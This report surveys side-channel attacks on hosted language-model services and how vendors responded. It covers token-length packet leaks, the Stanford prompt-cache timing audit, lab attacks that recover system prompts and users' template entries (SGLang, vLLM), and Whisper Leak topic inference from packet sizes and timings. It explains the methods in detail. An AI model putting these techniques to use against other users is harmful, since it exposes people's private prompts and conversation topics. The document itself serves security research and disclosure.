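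In Cloudflare's own test, a model on Workers AI was asked about Portugal. The four-letter token "Port" arrived in a packet of length 95 and the two-letter token "ug" in a packet of length 93, so the packet lengths revealed the difference in token length. Cloudflare streams messages as small structured records with the text in a field named "response". To hide the token lengths, it added a second field, "p", which holds a string of random length.

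In the published example, the two-character token " a" comes with 29 characters of padding and the nine-character token " southern" comes with two, so the shorter token produces the longer message. Cloudflare's customers did not have to change their code, because software reading the reply can ignore the extra field.

Cloudflare added padding to two products. Workers AI runs models on Cloudflare's own machines, and the company says it added the padding there immediately after learning of the research. AI Gateway passes requests to models run by other companies, and Cloudflare began padding every streamed reply that came through it, whether or not the provider had fixed the leak.

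But the gateway can protect only part of the route. It pads a reply after receiving it, so if the provider sends unpadded tokens, someone watching the connection between the provider and Cloudflare can still measure their lengths. The padding does protect a user on café Wi-Fi from others on the same network, which is probably the more common worry.

Cloudflare enabled its fix by default, saying that all users of both products were "now automatically protected" and mentioning no setting to turn on. It also acted quickly. The researchers contacted vendors around February 1, and Cloudflare had the fix running within about six weeks at most. Cloudflare reported that it had seen no malicious use of the flaw, but this is weak reassurance because an eavesdropper who only records traffic leaves no trace on the company's servers.

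### What OpenAI and Microsoft changed

The main evidence that OpenAI and Microsoft fixed the flaw is a short timeline in the final version of the paper. Weiss and colleagues write that the vendors acknowledged the flaw and patched their systems within the first month, except for Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic, which did not reply to repeated messages over six weeks. The researchers checked vendors' defenses for them and went public after confirming that the systems were protected. OpenAI paid them a bounty, and Microsoft gave them formal recognition.

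The timeline is good evidence that both companies did something by early March 2024, but it does not list the products each company patched or the remedy it used. The list of vulnerable services includes three from OpenAI (ChatGPT, the marketplace and the API) and one from Microsoft (the Copilot chatbot).

The preprint seems to contradict the timeline. In it, Weiss and colleagues say that vendors "have" the leak and that the team is still talking with them about securing their systems. They most likely wrote this before the fixes. They also list Cloudflare's Workers AI as vulnerable, although Cloudflare announced its fix on the day the preprint appeared. In the final version, they drop Cloudflare from the list and say that OpenAI, Microsoft and others "had" the leak before the disclosure.

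Other accounts add little. Kaspersky wrote that OpenAI, like Cloudflare, had already added padding, but did not say to which product or how it knew, and did not mention a fix by Microsoft. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (October 2024), Carlini and Nasr remarked in passing that their own attack still worked after "all services" had patched the length leak. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that four vendors never replied to Weiss and colleagues.

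OpenAI's API still had the leak in 2025, which suggests that OpenAI had not fixed all three of its services the year before. When McDonald and Bar Or measured the API that year, it was sending about one token per message, and message sizes alone were enough to identify a conversation's topic. They credit only Cloudflare with adding padding in response to the 2024 research, and describe OpenAI's padding of August 2025 as a result of their own report.

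OpenAI's first fix may have covered ChatGPT but not the API. McDonald and Bar Or tested only APIs, so their results are compatible with the ChatGPT website having padded its messages since early 2024. But Weiss and colleagues had listed the API as a vulnerable service and later reported that the vendors' systems were protected, which counts against this explanation.

OpenAI may also have fixed the API and later accidentally removed the fix. It did change how the API streamed text. Weiss and colleagues saw tokens sent in pairs in 2024, but by 2025 the API was sending them one at a time. That change made token lengths easier to read, and a rewrite of the streaming code could have removed a defense without anyone noticing. No public record shows that this happened.

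An incomplete fix is less likely, because every developer who used the API would have seen a field like Cloudflare's, and McDonald and Bar Or present OpenAI's "obfuscation" field as a new protection. Random padding still leaks some information, so a successful attack in 2025 does not prove that the API had no padding. OpenAI could also have padded the encrypted traffic in a less visible way, though nobody has reported that it did.

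The simplest explanation is that OpenAI patched only ChatGPT, but the public evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI could resolve the question by stating which services it changed in February 2024. Without that statement, a developer who read that OpenAI had patched the leak could not have known whether the patch covered the API.

Microsoft's case is simpler, because the two groups tested different products. Weiss and colleagues attacked Copilot in a browser, while McDonald and Bar Or, who both worked at Microsoft, tested models the company rents to developers through its Azure cloud. Azure was not on the 2024 list, so Microsoft could have fixed Copilot in February 2024 and left Azure unchanged. Microsoft added padding to Azure's models in October 2025, about 20 months after the Ben-Gurion group first reported the leak to the company.

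## Shared prompt caches: the Stanford timing audit, September 2024 to February 2025

In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues at Stanford University tested 17 companies that sell access to language models, to see whether one customer could use response times to learn what another had recently sent. Seven, including OpenAI and Microsoft, shared the prompt cache of at least one model among all their customers. The researchers notified the providers in October and published in February 2025. At least five providers made changes, but the researchers named only OpenAI's fix.

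The leading chat services did better than that total suggests. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared cached prompts only within a customer's organization, as both companies' documentation stated, and DeepSeek kept a separate cache for each user. These limits were already in place when the researchers ran their tests, so the disclosure can't have caused them. The audit mainly exposed exceptions: an OpenAI model for comparing and searching text, the same model on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and five smaller companies running Meta's open Llama models.

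### How the audit worked

The procedure appears in detail in an earlier version of the study, written as a Stanford senior project by Gu, Li and colleagues, *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. The researchers controlled both a "victim" account and an "attacker" account, and sent only meaningless text, so they did not have to probe any real customer's prompts. Each attempt to produce a cache hit had three steps:

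1. The victim account sends a random prompt of 5,000 tokens, once or several times, so that the service has a chance to cache it.
2. The attacker account sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens and 250 different ones at the end.
3. The attacker asks for a one-token reply and records how long it takes.

For comparison, the researchers also timed new 5,000-token prompts. Every prompt was a string of single letters separated by spaces, such as "m x N j R". Each letter is one token, so this format gave an exact length, and it made an accidental match with somebody else's prompt extremely unlikely. The changed ending ruled out a simpler explanation for a fast reply, that the service had stored a complete answer and returned it for an identical prompt.

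The researchers collected 250 response times of each kind, in random order, and compared them with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This test makes no assumption about how response times are distributed. It looks for the largest gap between two curves:

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

F_hit(t) is the share of attempted cache hits that returned within t seconds, and F_miss(t) is the corresponding share for new prompts. If 80% of the attempted hits returned within 0.3 seconds but only 15% of the new prompts did, the gap at 0.3 seconds would be 65 percentage points. Without caching, both sets of times come from the same distribution, so the gap should be small.

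The researchers reported caching only if a gap as large as the one they saw had less than a one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of arising without caching. They used a stricter threshold when they ran several tests on one model. By the usual approximation for samples of this size, a gap of about 28 percentage points would have been enough.

The audit had four stages. The first used identical prompts from a single account, and the second changed the prompts' endings. The third used two users in the same organization, and the fourth used two separate organizations. The researchers moved a model to the next stage only if they had detected caching in the previous one. From the second stage on, they tried 1, 5 and then 25 victim requests, stopping as soon as they had a clear result.

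A test with 25 victim requests needed 6,750 prompts, or nearly 34 million tokens. At the prices of the audited chat models, this cost between $1.69 and $8.44. Any customer could have afforded to run the test, as could any provider checking its own service.

### What the audit found

Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. For each model, the table gives the scope of the caching they found, the number of victim requests they needed to detect it, and the average precision. Average precision measures how well response times separated attempted hits from new prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

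| Provider and model | Cache scope | Victim requests needed | Precision, timed by the customer | Precision, timed by the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 25 | 0.80 | Not available |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 5 | 0.84 | Not available |
| Fireworks AI, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 1 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Lepton AI, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 5 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
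| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 25 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 1 | 0.90 | Not available |
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | All customers | 1 | Not available | 1.00 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | Organization | 1 | 0.84 | Not available |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | Organization | 1 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The audit's results list OpenAI twice, with different cache-sharing scopes. On Azure, the embedding model shared its cache across all users, while GPT-4o mini showed no sign of caching. Customers therefore could not assume that a company's other models cached prompts the same way as its chat model.

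An embedding model such as text-embedding-3-small turns a text into a list of numbers that software can compare with the lists for other texts. Companies use such models to search their own files, so the inputs can be long and confidential. But the leak in text-embedding-3-small was the hardest to detect. The researchers needed 25 victim requests before each measurement, and a real customer seldom sends the same document 25 times in a row. One likely reason they needed so many is that the provider spread requests over many machines, so the attacker's prompt often reached one that had not cached the victim's.

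The researchers name Anthropic, DeepSeek, Fireworks AI and OpenAI as examples of companies that had announced a caching feature. They don't name the other five companies in the table, so some of those may have cached prompts without telling customers or documenting it.

More than half of the services also reported their own processing time with each reply, often in undocumented fields. This time excludes network delay, and at Replicate it perfectly distinguished cache hits from misses. Withholding it would be an easy but partial fix, since customers could also detect most of the leaks by timing the replies themselves.

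The audit's timing tests could miss caching, as they did at DeepSeek. DeepSeek tells customers how many tokens of a prompt came from the cache, so Gu and colleagues knew they were getting hits, but the response times showed no significant difference. The token counts also let them confirm DeepSeek's statement that users did not share a cache. The tests also detected no caching at the remaining eight providers, which included Amazon, Google and Mistral. Those providers may have had no cache, or the hits may have been too hard to detect by timing. Percy Liang, who co-wrote the study, co-founded Together AI, one of the eight. The researchers disclosed this and said that they had treated every provider the same way and had shared nothing with the company before publication.

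The researchers also concluded from cache hits on prompts with different endings that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small was a decoder-only model, the design behind most chatbots. OpenAI had not disclosed the model's architecture. Separating customers' caches does not prevent this leak, because anyone can run the same test from a single account.

### Who changed what

The 60-day window began in October 2024, when Gu and colleagues reported their findings to every provider where they had detected caching. They presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

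The senior-project version already states that OpenAI had patched the sharing of text-embedding-3-small's cache across organizations. The fix applied to everyone. Other researchers cite the senior-project version with a 2024 date. If that date is right, OpenAI took at most three months to respond.

Gu and colleagues did not name the other providers that made changes. They notified eight companies, of which only Anthropic shared no cache across organizations. If at least five of the eight changed something, then besides OpenAI, at least three of the other six in the table (Microsoft, Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, Perplexity and Replicate) did so. Up to three may have done nothing, and some may only have updated their documentation. A customer of any of the six could not tell from the paper whether their provider had stopped sharing the cache.

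In the senior project, the researchers recommended ending cache sharing between organizations but called sharing within an organization reasonable if users knew about it. In the published paper, they recommended a stricter standard, a separate cache for each user. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models already met the first standard but not the second.

OpenAI had also received an earlier warning. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, measured faster replies from GPT-4o mini to repeated prompts on August 29, 2024, more than a month before OpenAI officially released prompt caching. In September they reported the problem to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the developers of open-source serving software. By late December, the timing difference at OpenAI was no longer stable, though the service still reported cache hits. OpenAI may have started to disguise the hits,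 or a change in how it distributed requests may have obscured the timing difference. If the change was a defense, OpenAI made it without publicity, and it would also have made it harder for members of the same organization to spy on each other.

### Why the Stanford researchers could not read unknown prompts

Gu and colleagues give several reasons why they failed to extract unknown prompts token by token. Each step can have thousands of plausible next tokens, and one wrong choice makes the rest of the extraction fail.

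The signal from a single token is also tiny. Song and colleagues estimate that a compressed model with 70 billion parameters takes about 0.45 milliseconds to process a token that is not in the cache, and almost no time to load one that is. In the Stanford audit, response times from GPT-4o mini ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.9 seconds, so a difference of half a millisecond is too small to distinguish from the noise. Guessing several tokens at once makes the signal larger but requires many more guesses. With 1,000 plausible tokens at each position, there are a million possible pairs.

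Averaging many measurements would normally reduce the noise, but here each guess is itself cached once the attacker sends it. To measure the same guess again, the attacker would need it to leave the cache and the victim to resend the prompt. OpenAI's cache also worked only for prompts longer than 1,024 tokens and matched them in steps of 128, so an attacker would have to guess 128 tokens correctly to see any change. The researchers thought this made extraction "all but impossible".

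They did not rule out future attacks, and three other groups had more success, on servers that they ran themselves.

### Three laboratory attacks

Song and colleagues targeted system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer places before each user's message. They built a chatbot on SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and attacked it over a local network. Every message made the chatbot send its system prompt to the model, so the attacker could put the prompt back in the cache whenever necessary. To remove old guesses, the attacker sent 15 unrelated requests, which cleared the cache in about five seconds. This avoided the problem that had prevented repeated measurements in the Stanford work.

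A second language model, trained on similar system prompts, suggested the next token. Increasing the number of measurements from one to ten raised the share of cached tokens the attack recognized from 88% to 99% and cut the share of wrong tokens it accepted from 10% to 0.3%. The full attack recovered tokens with 89% accuracy, averaging about 111 queries per token.

The recovered passages were mostly short, so that percentage can easily give the wrong impression. The attack recovered an average of fewer than 12 tokens from the 100 target prompts, out of 200, where it was most successful. The longest passage was 81 tokens, from the instructions for a travel planner. The attack stopped when its language model failed to produce the right token in 80 tries, so it was limited mainly by the model's guesses rather than by timing.

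Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, used the order of replies instead of their speed. Their attack, PromptPeek, exploits SGLang's default scheduling policy, which first serves the waiting request that shares the longest opening with text in the cache. Suppose the attacker knows a victim's prompt begins "Imagine you are". The attacker sends a batch of identical dummy requests that add an unlikely next word to this opening, then several guesses with plausible next words, then more dummies. The first dummies keep the server busy and put their text in the cache. A wrong guess then matches the cache less well than the dummies do and waits until they have finished, while a correct guess matches just as well and keeps its place between the two batches.

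Wu and colleagues tested this on one graphics processor running Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They reported a 95% success rate, including partial recoveries, when the attacker knew nothing about the prompts beforehand. They recovered 899 of 1,000 simple instructions in full, but only 56 of 180 prompts from an online marketplace, where unusual symbols and typing errors made the next token hard to predict. When the attacker knew the marketplace template and needed only the user's entries, full recoveries rose to 170 of 180. In one example, the attacker learned a person's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests.

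Most tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but the beginning of "Frankish", in a question about European history, took 4,093 without background knowledge and 24 with it. The attacker also had the advantage of generating guesses with the same model as the target.

A known template was essential to the third attack. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *InputSnatch*, simulated a medical service that inserts a patient's age, gender, illnesses, symptoms and other details into a fixed prompt. They ran Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters on vLLM, another popular open-source serving program. For a prompt of n tokens, of which k are already in the cache, they modeled the processing time as

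time ∝ (n − k) × n

For instance, if half of an 800-token prompt is in the cache, processing takes half as long. The attacker can therefore estimate how much of a guess matched, settle the first field, and move on to the next.

Zheng and colleagues then imposed limits like those of a commercial service: five minutes for each attack, 5,000 requests a minute, and a cache of 250,000 tokens. Their best method for recovering illnesses got them exactly right in 62% of cases. The best method for recovering the complete input was a different one, which succeeded in 12.5% of cases. Random guesses based on common answers in the training data found the illness 45.5% of the time, so much of the success came from knowing what patients usually write. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker cannot tell which patient an entry belongs to unless the text identifies the person.

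### How serious was the leak?

In the senior project, Gu and colleagues objected that the first version of Song and colleagues' attack ran locally without internet delay, relied on knowing what kind of prompts to expect, cleared the cache explicitly and needed an average of 234 measurements per token. They considered such attacks unlikely to threaten real users at that time. In a later revision, Song and colleagues halved the number of measurements and cleared the cache with ordinary requests that any user could send. They still attacked a server on their own network and left unstable internet connections to future research.

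PromptPeek faces a different obstacle on a public service. Its requests must reach the same graphics processor as the victim's and wait in the same queue, and a large provider has many processors. Wu and colleagues also left open whether an attacker could overcome this obstacle. They had notified OpenAI, Anthropic, SGLang's developers and ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. When they published, ByteDance was the only provider to have acknowledged the problem, and three of the paper's authors worked there.

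OpenAI's 128-token steps seem a strong defense in light of Song and colleagues' own simulations. They estimated what would happen if the cache matched only whole groups of tokens:

| Tokens per group | Recovery rate | Queries per token, including failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 215 |
| 2 | 81.0% | 287 |
| 3 | 67.5% | 337 |
| 4 | 49.0% | 471 |

Guessing tokens in groups of four cut the simulated recovery rate nearly in half. The simulation did not test larger groups, but guessing 128 tokens of someone's private text at once is clearly much harder than guessing four. A known template can make it easier, because a group of 128 tokens might then contain only a few unknown words.

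The laboratory results are most relevant to organizations that run their own servers. A bank or hospital that installs SGLang or vLLM for its staff may have one machine, a fast local network and standard prompts that every employee can see, which is close to the conditions in the three papers. The serving software's defaults therefore matter as much to these organizations as a cloud provider's policy does to its customers.

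Some applications use a semantic cache, which stores complete answers and returns one whenever a new question is similar enough in meaning to an old one. These caches are easier to attack than prompt caches. The attacker does not need the victim's exact words, and does not need careful statistics because a hit takes milliseconds and a miss can take seconds. Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could learn that someone had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. Five probes detected 95.4% of such questions. When the victim had asked about the same person with a different illness, the attack wrongly reported a match 15% of the time. Gu and colleagues did not test semantic caches, so their results do not show how many live services were exposed in this way.

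For commercial services, the most realistic danger in 2024 was that an attacker could confirm a guess about a long text. Song and colleagues demonstrated this with DeepSeek's public service. They built a document-summarizing application and tested it with 200 documents of interest to an attacker, each about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long. After a simulated victim uploaded some of them, the attacker submitted each one and treated any reply that began within two seconds as a cache hit. This identified the victim's documents with 89% accuracy and a 5% false-positive rate. A competitor could use this method to find out whether a law firm was studying a certain merger agreement, but would learn nothing new about the agreement's contents.

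This result is hard to reconcile with the Stanford team's, which showed no timing difference at DeepSeek. The documents were longer than the Stanford prompts, which makes the time saved by caching easier to detect. But Song and colleagues also reported clear differences at DeepSeek with prompts of 200 to 2,000 tokens, so length alone can't explain the discrepancy. The two groups tested on different dates and probably over different network routes, since the Stanford team worked from California. Either difference could have affected the noise in the timings.

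The groups' findings about DeepSeek's cache scope are consistent. In their August survey of 11 services, Song and colleagues marked DeepSeek, Claude and five others as sharing caches, but they had only repeated their own requests and do not describe using separate accounts. The survey is evidence that those services cached prompts, but only the Stanford audit tested who could share the caches. In the document experiment, the victim and the attacker both used one application, which sent everything to DeepSeek through a single account. DeepSeek therefore treated them as one user, and separating caches by account did not protect them from each other. The same can happen with gateways, which pass many customers' requests on to model providers. *CacheProbe* (2026) later examined these services.

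## Conversation topics from packet patterns: Whisper Leak and the second round of padding, 2025

Cloudflare's padding of March 2024 disguised the length of each token, but an eavesdropper could still see when each message arrived. In late 2024, two research groups showed that the timing of a reply's messages, and the number of tokens in each, depend on what the model is writing. In June 2025, McDonald and Bar Or began warning AI companies about an attack they called Whisper Leak, which could reveal the topic of a conversation from message sizes and timings together. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes by the time they published in November. Microsoft tested its own fix and found that it weakened the attack but did not stop it.

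### Why some tokens arrive faster than others

In speculative decoding, a smaller, faster model can draft the next few tokens, say five. The large model then checks all five at once, which takes much less time than generating them. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one with its own, and the small model starts drafting again. According to Carlini and Nasr, this can double a large model's speed.

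How much time speculative decoding saves depends on how predictable the text is. A small model can count to 50 as well as a large one, so the large model accepts most of its drafts, but it rejects most of them if the user asks for 50 random numbers. Predictable text therefore tends to arrive in quick bursts and unpredictable text more slowly, and encryption does not hide the difference in timing.

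OpenAI seems to have adopted some technique of this kind between 2023 and 2024. Carlini and Nasr found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard questions at the same speed. A preview of GPT-4 Turbo was 10% faster on easy questions than on hard ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast. They could tell from timing alone, with 94.7% accuracy, whether a user of GPT-3.5 had asked for the first 50 numbers or for 50 random ones. Using both timing and message sizes on the ChatGPT website, they distinguished medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time. In both tests the attacker chose between only two possibilities, which is much easier than picking one topic out of everything people discuss.

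Carlini and Nasr told OpenAI about the leak in January 2024 and Anthropic in April, and they report no fix from either company. The version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released that April was more exposed than earlier versions. Their attack on GPT-3.5 stopped working after about a month, but OpenAI may only have changed how it ran the model, in which case an attacker could collect new timings and start again.

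One suggested defense was to send tokens at a fixed rate, with an empty message whenever no token was ready. At one message every 10 milliseconds, users would notice no delay, but the service would send 50% to 300% more data. At one message every 80 milliseconds, the extra data would fall below 10%, but each token would arrive 4 to 13 milliseconds later.

Message sizes also leak information, because the service may send all the accepted tokens in one larger message. Wei and colleagues tried their 50-question attack on a cloud server running vLLM, with the user more than 1,500 miles away. Using message sizes, the attack identified the right medical question 77.6% of the time when the model's randomness setting was low, and 24% when it was high. Using timing alone, it succeeded at most 14.4% of the time, because network delays obscured the timing differences.

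Wei and colleagues then padded every token to the same length. At the low randomness setting, the attack still identified 40% to 50% of the questions with one form of speculative decoding and about 80% with another, because a message carrying four padded tokens is still larger than a message carrying one. A vendor that uses speculative decoding therefore has to hide the size of each message as well as the length of each token.

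### How Whisper Leak recognizes a topic

McDonald and Bar Or recorded the size of every encrypted message in a reply and the delay before it, then trained classifiers to recognize the pattern that one topic produces. They did not target any particular technique.

The topic was whether money laundering is legal. A language model wrote 100 versions of the question, from "Is it a no-no to launder money?" to requests for legal precedents. The researchers sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They inserted extra spaces at random to make each prompt different, so that prompt caching would not distort the timings. They also kept 20 of the 100 versions out of the training data to test the classifiers on new wordings.

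Whisper Leak tested three classifiers on packet sizes and the time gaps between packets. LightGBM combines the results of many small decision trees. An LSTM is a neural network that reads the sizes and gaps in order. The third classifier was an adapted version of DistilBERT, a small language model. The researchers sorted the sizes and gaps into 50 bands each and gave every band its own token, so that DistilBERT could read network traffic as it would read a sentence.

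### What the scores mean

Each classifier gives a conversation a score, and the attacker flags every conversation above some cutoff. Two measures describe the result:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all conversations on the topic

Suppose 100 conversations are about money laundering and the attacker flags 50, 40 of them correctly. Precision is 80% and recall is 40%. A lower cutoff for flagging would catch more of the 100 but usually cause more false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes this trade-off across all cutoffs, and a perfect classifier scores 100%.

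A classifier that guesses at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of conversations that are on the topic. That share was about 46% in the data collected here, slightly below the 50% that McDonald and Bar Or give as the random level. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported the AUPRC as "attack accuracy", which is a different measure.

The table gives the best score from any of the three classifiers, grouped by the company that hosted the models. The last column gives the date of any fix that McDonald and Bar Or report.

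| Host | Models tested | Best AUPRC | Estimated tokens per message | Fix in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2 | 99.9–100% | 1 | September |
| xAI | 2 | 99.0–99.9% | 1 | August |
| Alibaba | 2 | 99.0–99.1% | 4.4 | None named |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 98.3–99.4% | 1 | None named |
| Lambda | 2 | 97.7–97.8% | 1 | None named |
| Groq | 2 | 97.6–99.7% | 1 | None named |
| OpenAI | 4 | 97.1–98.9% | 1 | August |
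| Microsoft Azure | 6 | 76.9–99.9% | 1 | October |
| Anthropic | 1 | 91.2% | 6 | None named |
| Google | 3 | 81.9–84.0% | 18–56 | None named |
| Amazon | 2 | 71.2–77.5% | 1–2.2 | None named |

McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%. Their detailed results show 12 above 98%, one at exactly 98.0% and 17 above 97%, so the text probably contains an error, though it makes little difference to the conclusion.

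The attack's success depended on the host as well as the model. Against GPT-4.1 mini, it scored 98.0% on OpenAI's own service and 89.7% on Azure, although both services sent about one token per message. The attack scored high on most of the exposed models using message sizes alone.

### From the laboratory to 10,000 conversations

Almost half of the conversations in the experiment were about money laundering, but the topic would be very rare in the ordinary traffic an internet provider sees. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the results for 10,000 unrelated conversations to each one on the topic. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at a recall of 20%, meaning that the attacker would catch one target conversation in five with no false alarms. For eight of those models, projected precision was still 100% at a recall of 50%.

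These figures are less secure than they look, because the researchers did not test the classifiers on anything like 10,000 unrelated conversations. The projections imply a test set of about 2,340, a fifth of those collected. For three OpenAI models and one from Alibaba, projected precision falls from 100% to 10.5% as recall rises from 20% to 50%. A single false alarm among 2,340 conversations would produce exactly that drop:

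0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,340) ≈ 10.5%

The 0.5 is the attacker's average chance of catching a target conversation, and 10,000/2,340, or about 4.3, is the expected number of false alarms.

The test produced no false alarms in 2,340 conversations, but by a standard rule of thumb the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,340, or about 13 per 10,000. At that rate and a recall of 20%, fewer than 2% of the attacker's flags would be correct, so the data are consistent with an attack that is nearly useless for surveillance as well as one that is nearly perfect.

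McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that the projections extrapolate far beyond the test and recommend interpreting them conservatively. In its announcement, Microsoft adds that the amount and variety of the data limit the estimates, but still calls the attack a practical threat.

A real attacker may well do better. McDonald and Bar Or collected 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Azure and found that the attack kept improving as they added training data. An eavesdropper could also watch one person over many conversations, or use the longer packet pattern of a conversation with several turns. But the unrelated Quora questions were about subjects such as rainbows and coding courses, which are easy to tell apart from financial crime. A question about the legality of tax evasion might produce a reply much more like those on the target topic, and the experiment doesn't measure how often the classifiers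 would confuse them.

### Who responded

McDonald and Bar Or, the Microsoft researchers who found the leak, began notifying companies in June 2025 with help from Microsoft's security response team. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place in August and Mistral in September. Microsoft followed in October after rating the risk as moderate. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied despite repeated messages. McDonald and Bar Or do not name these providers.

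It is also unclear how many companies the researchers contacted. "Whisper Leak" reports that they notified 28 providers, but the 28 models they tested came from only 11 hosts. They may have counted each model as a provider, or also contacted companies that made the models but did not host them for the test. For example, they thank Meta, whose Llama models they reached through Groq and Lambda. Four fixes would be a modest result if they contacted 11 companies, and a poor one if they contacted 28.

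The fixes also did not cover many of the most exposed models. Of the 17 models that scored above 97%, nine came from the four companies that responded. The other eight came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Groq and Lambda. Those companies may have acted later or without telling the researchers, but neither the paper nor Microsoft's announcement shows that they did.

This makes some of the advice to users hard to follow. Microsoft recommends choosing providers that have fixed the leak, but names only four. It also suggests using a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through an encrypted connection to another company's server. A VPN makes traffic harder to interpret for someone on the same Wi-Fi, but does not necessarily hide packet sizes and timings. Carlini and Nasr point out that researchers have long used these patterns to identify the websites people visit through VPNs. Turning off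 streaming is more reliable, but many users have no setting for it.

### The new padding fields

OpenAI's fix adds a field named "obfuscation" to each streamed piece of text. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one user posted two messages containing this field. The token "Yes" came with 13 random characters and a comma came with 15, so the text and padding totaled 16 characters in each message.

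This may be a coincidence, but it fits OpenAI's statement that the field is meant "to normalize payload sizes". Microsoft instead describes the field as random text of variable length. If OpenAI does pad short messages to a fixed size, its padding hides token lengths better than Cloudflare's, which varies at random. Unusually long tokens would still stand out, such as the forum user's example of a token made of 100 hyphens.

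The padding is on by default, with an opt-out for developers. In its API reference as of September 2026, OpenAI tells them to set "include_obfuscation" to false to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI.

OpenAI's condition covers only part of the route. Many applications receive the reply on the developer's server and then stream it to the user over a second connection. Unless the developer passes the padding on or adds more, someone on the user's Wi-Fi can still measure the tokens on that connection. Cloudflare's gateway has a gap on the connection to the model provider instead.

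The first version had gaps. The forum user reported that developers could turn padding off in Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's two main interfaces for text, but not in ordinary streaming through the newer one, Responses. By September 2026, they could turn it off in Responses too. The user also saw no padding on tool calls, the messages a model generates to make other software do something. These messages can contain private information, such as a search query or the text of an email.

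Mistral's fix adds a field named "p", the same name Cloudflare had used the year before. Microsoft says Mistral's fix has a similar effect to OpenAI's and that Azure copied OpenAI's approach. Microsoft does not mention a way to turn off Mistral's or Azure's fix, and it does not describe xAI's fix.

The Russian company Yandex may have adopted padding later. *Create a request*, part of Yandex's API documentation, listed an "include_obfuscation" option in June 2026. The listing alone does not show that Yandex pads its replies. The surrounding settings closely resemble OpenAI's, so Yandex may have copied the option to stay compatible with software written for OpenAI.

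### A security fix inside the GPT-5 release

OpenAI did not announce its padding as a response to Whisper Leak. McDonald and Bar Or cite an update to OpenAI's Python library, which many developers use to connect to its models, as the source for the change. NewReleases' *pypi openai 1.99.2* (2025), a copy of the release notes, dates this version to August 7, 2025, and lists one new feature, "adds GPT-5 and new API features". OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for the same day covers the GPT-5 models, a new reasoning setting and a new kind of tool call, but not the padding.

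Developers could still learn the field's purpose from OpenAI's documentation, which describes it as a "mitigation to certain side-channel attacks" without naming the attack or the researchers. This is close to a quiet fix, but OpenAI had a good reason to say little in August, because a detailed announcement would have exposed users of Mistral and Azure, which had not yet fixed the leak. That reason no longer applied after November.

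### How much does padding help?

McDonald and Bar Or collected their main results before any vendor had deployed a fix. They later tested Azure's padding by recording conversations with GPT-4o mini with and without it. They also simulated two other defenses on recordings from OpenAI's version of the same model.

| Defense | How tested | AUPRC without | AUPRC with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Live, on Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% |
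| Grouping five tokens per message | Simulated, OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting dummy messages | Simulated, OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Microsoft concluded that Azure's padding had weakened the attack enough that it was "no longer a practical risk". That conclusion is easier to defend for mass surveillance than the fall of less than five points suggests. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4% AUPRC against unpadded GPT-4o mini on Azure, about the same as against the padded version in the later test. At a ratio of 10,000 to one, its projected precision was only 2.3% at 10% recall, so nearly all of the attacker's flags would be wrong. Against models where it scored above 97%, its projected precision at the same recall was 100%. A few points of AUPRC can therefore separate a usable attack from an unusable one, although a single false alarm would again be enough to produce the 2.3%.

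The conclusion is much weaker for an eavesdropper who already suspects someone. An employer or police force watching a few dozen conversations can tolerate some false alarms, so a classifier scoring 92.9% could be useful to them. Padding also does little to hide timing or the total number of messages, which reveals the reply's approximate length. McDonald and Bar Or are more cautious in the paper than Microsoft is in its announcement. They say the attack is "likely" impractical with current techniques and that better ones could change this.

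The test also used only one model and one classifier, LightGBM, which was not the strongest of the three against this model in the main experiment. LightGBM scored 91.3% there without padding, less than the 92.9% it later scored with padding. The two sets of recordings may have differed in size or mix, but the comparison suggests that test conditions can affect the score as much as padding does.

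Other models may benefit more than GPT-4o mini, which the researchers chose for the comparison because it was both highly exposed and resistant to the defenses they tried. For example, when the attack used only message sizes, dummy messages cut its score against xAI's Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1%. But dummy messages typically double or triple traffic.

The amount of padding also matters. Wei and colleagues added a random number of bytes to each message, up to a limit, and measured how often their attack still identified the right question from a set of 50. They compared three kinds of speculative decoding. The first reuses word sequences the model has already produced, the second relies on a small draft model, and the third looks up likely continuations in a store of past conversations.

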